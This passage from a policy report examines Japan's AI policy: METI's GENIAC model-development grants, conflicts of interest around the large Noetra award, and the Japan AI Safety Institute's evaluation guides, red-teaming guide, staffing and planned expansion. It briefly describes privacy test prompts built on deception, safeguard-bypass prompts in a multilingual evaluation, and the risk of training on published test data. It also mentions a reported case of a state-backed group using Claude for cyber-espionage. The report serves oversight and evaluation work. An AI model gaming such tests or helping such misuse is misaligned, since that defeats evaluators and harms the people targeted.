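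Nobody can say what these companies would have built without the grants. Rakuten, Ricoh and a Toyota subsidiary, which have all taken part, could presumably have paid for a six-month project themselves. A start-up might have built a smaller model, or nothing. Comparing applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost would help show what effect the grants had. NEDO could arrange this, since all applicants agree to let the government share their information with researchers who evaluate the policy. In December 2025 NEDO invited bids for a study of how to get the most out of GENIAC's results, which is a separate question from whether the grants changed what companies built.

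The best case for domestic capability is that it insures against losing access to foreign models. In June 2026 American export controls interrupted Anthropic's supply of Claude Fable 5, then its latest model, and the company could not start restoring it until 1 July. A Japanese hospital or factory that relies on a foreign model has no say in such a decision. A weaker model that nobody abroad can withdraw may be worth paying for, even if companies prefer the foreign one when it is available. Keeping sensitive factory data in Japan is another advantage.

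But the insurance is incomplete, because Noetra's computing centre depends on Nvidia and American export controls could affect it too. Subsidies for Google and Microsoft computing in the first cycle would have added to the digital deficit, at least in the short run. The Noetra award also fits poorly with the 2023 advice to respect the market. GENIAC makes small awards to many developers and can drop the ones that fail. With Noetra, METI has committed most of its money for AI models to a single group of very large companies, which will be much harder to abandon.

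### Paying developers and guiding them

GENIAC's money comes with few conditions on AI safety. NEDO's call for the fourth cycle covers trade secrets, export controls and research fraud at length, but does not mention the AI Guidelines for Business. METI's conditions for GENIAC models include no safety test either. The ministry could easily add one, since recipients already have to follow its instructions on datasets and outside models. GENIAC gives applicants extra points for pay rises but none for respecting the AI principles, although METI's experts had wanted public procurement to reward this.

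GENIAC has addressed safety mainly through its prize. The 2025 contest offered at least 210 million yen to people who could find risks in generative AI and show how to reduce them, and NEDO cited the Guidelines as background. Neither theme of the 2026 contest is about safety, though Noetra lists safety features among its development goals.

METI's two roles also overlap inside the ministry. The Digital Economy Division, Habuka's old office, shared responsibility for GENIAC's new data and robotics projects in May 2026. METI has put 387.3 billion yen into one developer, which gives it a reason to want that developer to succeed quickly and to avoid guidance that would slow it down. Wang and Yokoyama's worry that the AI Promotion Act could hinder later regulation seems to apply even more to large subsidies. Three months before the Noetra award, version 1.2 of the Guidelines softened the wording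 on the code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. There is no evidence that the two decisions were connected, but METI would find it hard to rule out a connection.

Takuya Watanabe, who heads METI's AI Industry Strategy Office, told a workshop on the Noetra project in July 2026 that the ministry would prioritize transparency and public access to the results. This is welcome, but it does not make METI independent of the developer. The better safeguard is that MIC co-writes the Guidelines and outside experts comment on the drafts. The Guidelines also carry no penalties, so METI cannot favor its grant recipients by sparing them fines.

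There is also a good argument for having one ministry do both jobs. GENIAC recipients must cooperate when METI asks for information about their models, so officials can learn things they would otherwise not know. So far the required tests measure performance, but METI could also ask how the models fail.

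## The Japan AI Safety Institute and its host agency

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is the government's specialist body on how AI systems fail. Britain and the United States created similar institutes around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The following month, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of a Japanese one, which opened in February 2024. It works out how to evaluate AI systems, writes guides for companies, and represents Japan among its foreign counterparts.

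### Who directs it

Twelve ministries and agencies and five public bodies take part in J-AISI, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The public bodies are IPA, AIST, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. A council of senior officials, led by the Cabinet Office, sets government policy on AI safety. A steering committee of lower-ranking officials and the five bodies reviews J-AISI's projects. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the committee. She is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings and used to research AI at IBM.

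The secretariat does the institute's daily work. It is housed in IPA, and its staff are IPA employees. IPA is changing its English name to Innovation Platform Agency but keeping its initials.

METI's influence comes mostly through IPA, which it supervises together with the Digital Agency. The ministers responsible for an agency of this type set its medium-term goals, approve its plans and appoint its head. METI also handles some of J-AISI's money. Under METI's *Promoting the Fundamental Strengthening of the AI Safety Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, METI grants them to IPA, and IPA hires private companies for much of the work. The plan names the official in charge only as "Office Director Watanabe", presumably the Takuya Watanabe whose METI office is responsible for the Noetra project. METI hopes the plan will lead to more private investment in AI.

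METI is one of twelve ministries on the council, so it does not control the council and cannot set AI safety policy alone. It also cannot use J-AISI to hold back a product, because J-AISI is advisory and has no power to license models, block them or demand access to them. When the government investigates harm from AI under the AI Promotion Act, J-AISI can provide technical help, but the ministries decide what to do, and the Act limits them to guidance and advice.

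In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed that the Cabinet Office jointly supervise J-AISI's work and share the cost with METI. This would require a change in the law, and J-AISI's July 2026 overview still listed IPA under only METI and the Digital Agency. The proposal would matter most if J-AISI tested Noetra's model, because under the current arrangement METI would be both paying the developer and supervising the agency that employs the testers.

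### From a question to a test result

J-AISI's central document is the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, at version 1.10 since March 2025. It is for developers and providers, and has ten perspectives from which to examine a system:

- control of toxic output
- prevention of misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
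- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability, meaning that others can check how the system was built and tested

For each perspective, the guide describes what could go wrong, the state to aim for, and sample questions. An evaluator picks the perspectives that matter for the system, turns the questions into tests, and repeats the tests as the system changes. Version 1.10 added examples for multimodal systems.

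For the travel-booking agent, an evaluator assessing privacy might ask whether the agent reveals one customer's details to another. That question is too vague to test, so the evaluator adds invented customers to a test copy of the system and writes, say, 200 prompts. In some, the user asks outright where a certain Ms Tanaka is staying. In others, the user claims to be her husband or hides the request in a complaint about a bill. The evaluator records refusal as the correct response to each prompt, then runs all 200 and compares the system's replies with the expected ones. If the system refuses 194 times, it scores 97%.

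A 97% score might be good enough for mildly rude replies, but six leaks in 200 attempts would be alarming in a system with real customers. As with human approval of bookings, the company has to decide what is acceptable. The score also covers only the tricks the evaluator thought of.

Many companies found the middle step, turning questions into tests, too hard. It took specialist knowledge and much trial and error, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). In September 2025 J-AISI therefore released a free, open-source evaluation tool with ready-made test data based on its guides. Companies can run it as it is or adapt the code and data to their own products. The drawback is that developers can train on the published test data. J-AISI cannot forbid this, unlike NEDO, which can forbid its grant recipients to do so.

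A second guide covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. Red teaming complements fixed tests because a person can change tactics after each reply. The guide explains how a company can plan, run and report on an exercise. J-AISI tried the method on a prototype system and in March 2025 added detailed procedures and a sample report.

J-AISI has also published guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents, and appointing a chief AI officer, though their effect is hard to judge. About ten companies joined a task force on the evaluation tool in October 2025, and more than 30 organisations take part in working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. These figures show interest, but they do not measure how many products companies have tested or fixed as a result.

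### Standards and certificates

Agile governance relies on auditors and certification bodies, which need agreed standards to check against. For AI, most of these standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. J-AISI staff help run the Japanese side of the committee's work and attend its general meetings.

The best-known SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risk. J-AISI contributed to the Japanese edition, JIS Q 42001. Its staff then chaired the committees that drafted JIS Q 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, and JIS Q 42006, on the bodies that audit and certify AI management.

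A management certificate shows that a company has procedures, but it doesn't show that the company's product works. J-AISI is therefore studying "joint certification", which would combine a management certificate with an evaluation of the product. The idea is sensible, but it needs product tests that certifiers trust, and those don't exist yet for most uses of AI. SC 42 is still working on ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for assessing whether AI systems meet requirements.

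AIST had worked on product quality for years before J-AISI existed. Its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, first published in 2020, starts from what users need, such as safety, performance and fairness, and works back to properties that engineers can check during development. For a car that must detect pedestrians at night in the rain, engineers first list the conditions the car will meet, then check that the training data covers each of them, that the trained model is accurate, and that small changes in the image don't cause errors. They keep checking after the car goes on sale. The method suits a system with one defined task but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can list everything that people will ask it.

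J-AISI's extra budget for fiscal 2025 pays AIST to study the safety of robots that work beside people. The goal is to produce guidelines and an international standard. Japan has more to offer here than on general language models because its manufacturers have long experience with industrial robots.

### Testing with other countries

J-AISI belongs to a network of institutes that first met in November 2024 at the initiative of the United States. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "Safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year but J-AISI has kept.

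The members run joint tests to learn whether different teams can measure the same thing in the same way. The second exercise, published in June 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore's institute led it, and Japan took part. The teams tested two models with downloadable weights, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers both assessed the answers.

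The safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the AI judge, so a poor score in one language may partly reflect poor marking. The teams also found that literal translation was not enough, because a prompt must make sense in the local culture to be a fair test. The exercise did not rank the latest commercial models, but it gives Japan a good reason to have its own testers, because a developer in California that tests mainly in English could miss failures that Japanese users would encounter.

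J-AISI also works with individual countries. It held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants (Akinai, 2026, *Japanese and South Korean AI Safety Bodies Hold First Joint Technical Meeting*).

### Frontier models

On 29 October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks, and to exchange views on where AI is heading. The main points the Japanese government has published do not include access to models before release.

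When the Cabinet Office reviewed J-AISI's work in April 2026, J-AISI had not evaluated a frontier model by itself, before or after release. The review, in *Direction for Strengthening AISI's Functions* (2026), found that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so had produced only guides for companies. NEC and other contractors had built the open-source tool that J-AISI released under its own name, and NII had made a dataset that J-AISI passed to other countries, also in its own name. Nobody at J-AISI was checking models for hidden backdoors or attempts to steer users' political views.

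A small institute can reasonably buy in tools, and may do well to use the work of larger institutes. But when contractors leave, they take much of what they learned with them, and the Cabinet Office also found that J-AISI was not directing the research institutes whose results it used.

The Japanese government did gain access to an advanced American model soon afterwards. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported on 2 June that Anthropic had given the government access to Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the purpose was to strengthen Japan's cyber defences. That is different from testing whether a model is safe to release, and about 50 organisations had already been using Mythos since April.

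J-AISI's lack of legal power does not explain why it is behind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's institute cannot compel companies to hand over models either, yet it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. It relies on developers' goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider fragile. Developers have more to gain from letting the British institute test their models than from letting J-AISI do so, because the British institute has had many more staff, much more money and priority access to computing.

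### Thirty people

J-AISI's March 2026 status report lists about 30 staff, including part-timers, compared with about 200 at the British institute and about 60 each at the American institute and the EU's AI Office. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AISI Recruitment and Secondment Guide* (2025) lists 35 staff in December, of whom 20 were full-time. The funding gap with the British institute was larger than the staffing gap. The Cabinet Office lists 380 million yen for J-AISI from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, and initial funding of 100 million pounds, or about 20 billion yen, for the British institute.

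J-AISI's status report says growth is difficult because AI specialists are scarce and limits on public-sector pay make it hard to attract them. The report also describes J-AISI as a "virtual organization" that is slow to respond because it has several layers of control and many member bodies with different rules for handling information. The structure gives every ministry a say, which helps J-AISI write guidance that all of them will accept but is much less useful when a new model needs testing within days.

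Borrowing staff from companies is one way for J-AISI to bring in people it could not otherwise hire under the pay limits. Secondees keep their jobs, and IPA pays their employers at its own rates. Full-time secondees return to their companies once a month to report and to collect requests. A secondee's employer may bid for J-AISI contracts, except on projects the secondee works on directly. The rules would need to be tighter if J-AISI began testing products made by these companies or their rivals.

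### The expansion

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, like Britain's. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted four days later, called for J-AISI to double its staff immediately. The government provided 8.8 billion yen from the extra budget for fiscal 2025, more than twenty times the previous year's sum. The LDP committee wanted J-AISI to become a place where the world's developers have their frontier models tested before release. It also asked that J-AISI be free to pay experts more than civil servants earn.

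The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 would increase the institute's staff from about 30 to 60 in the first year and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the number the prime minister asked for. The government was also arranging for ministries to lend 13 officials by about July, for one or two years each. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and finance, and three on security. These officials can help with administration and links to ministries, but they are unlikely to become expert testers in that time.

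J-AISI was given new tasks along with the new staff. The April plan cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a group backed by the Chinese government had used Claude to carry out most of a cyber-espionage campaign, with people doing only 10% to 20% of the work. The plan asks J-AISI to collect and assess information on AI incidents, including foreign ones that existing reporting channels miss, and share it with the cybersecurity, defence and national security authorities. J-AISI is also to examine whether new models could enable serious misuse, starting with language models from companies that have signed memoranda with it and later moving to agents and robots. After Mythos appeared, the government drafted a revised Basic Plan in June that promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on such risks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on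 AI risks*.

The results so far are mostly preparation. In *JAI-Trust*, Murakami (2026) presented a project in May to build Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI. Under its plan for the extra money, METI aims to produce by March 2027 a guide and a testing tool for the newest systems, such as agents; three published datasets; a program for evaluating AI; and a scheme for certifying AI systems. By July, J-AISI had merged its six teams into three, including one for evaluation and research, and had a third deputy director, Satoshi Sekine.

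Progress on hiring is less clear. The Cabinet Office counted 31 people in April 2026, including some who also had posts at IPA or RIKEN. That was four fewer than J-AISI counted in December, but the two may have counted part-timers differently. The July overview gives no headcount, so it does not show whether the institute is on course to have 60 people by March 2027.

J-AISI may soon have to do more than advise companies that want its help. According to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), on 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require businesses with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the government. Ministers could issue orders backed by penalties. J-AISI is the obvious candidate to measure which models are above that level and judge whether the safety measures work, but its roadmap for fiscal 2026 still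 focuses on building the test environment, with regular evaluations to follow by fiscal 2028.
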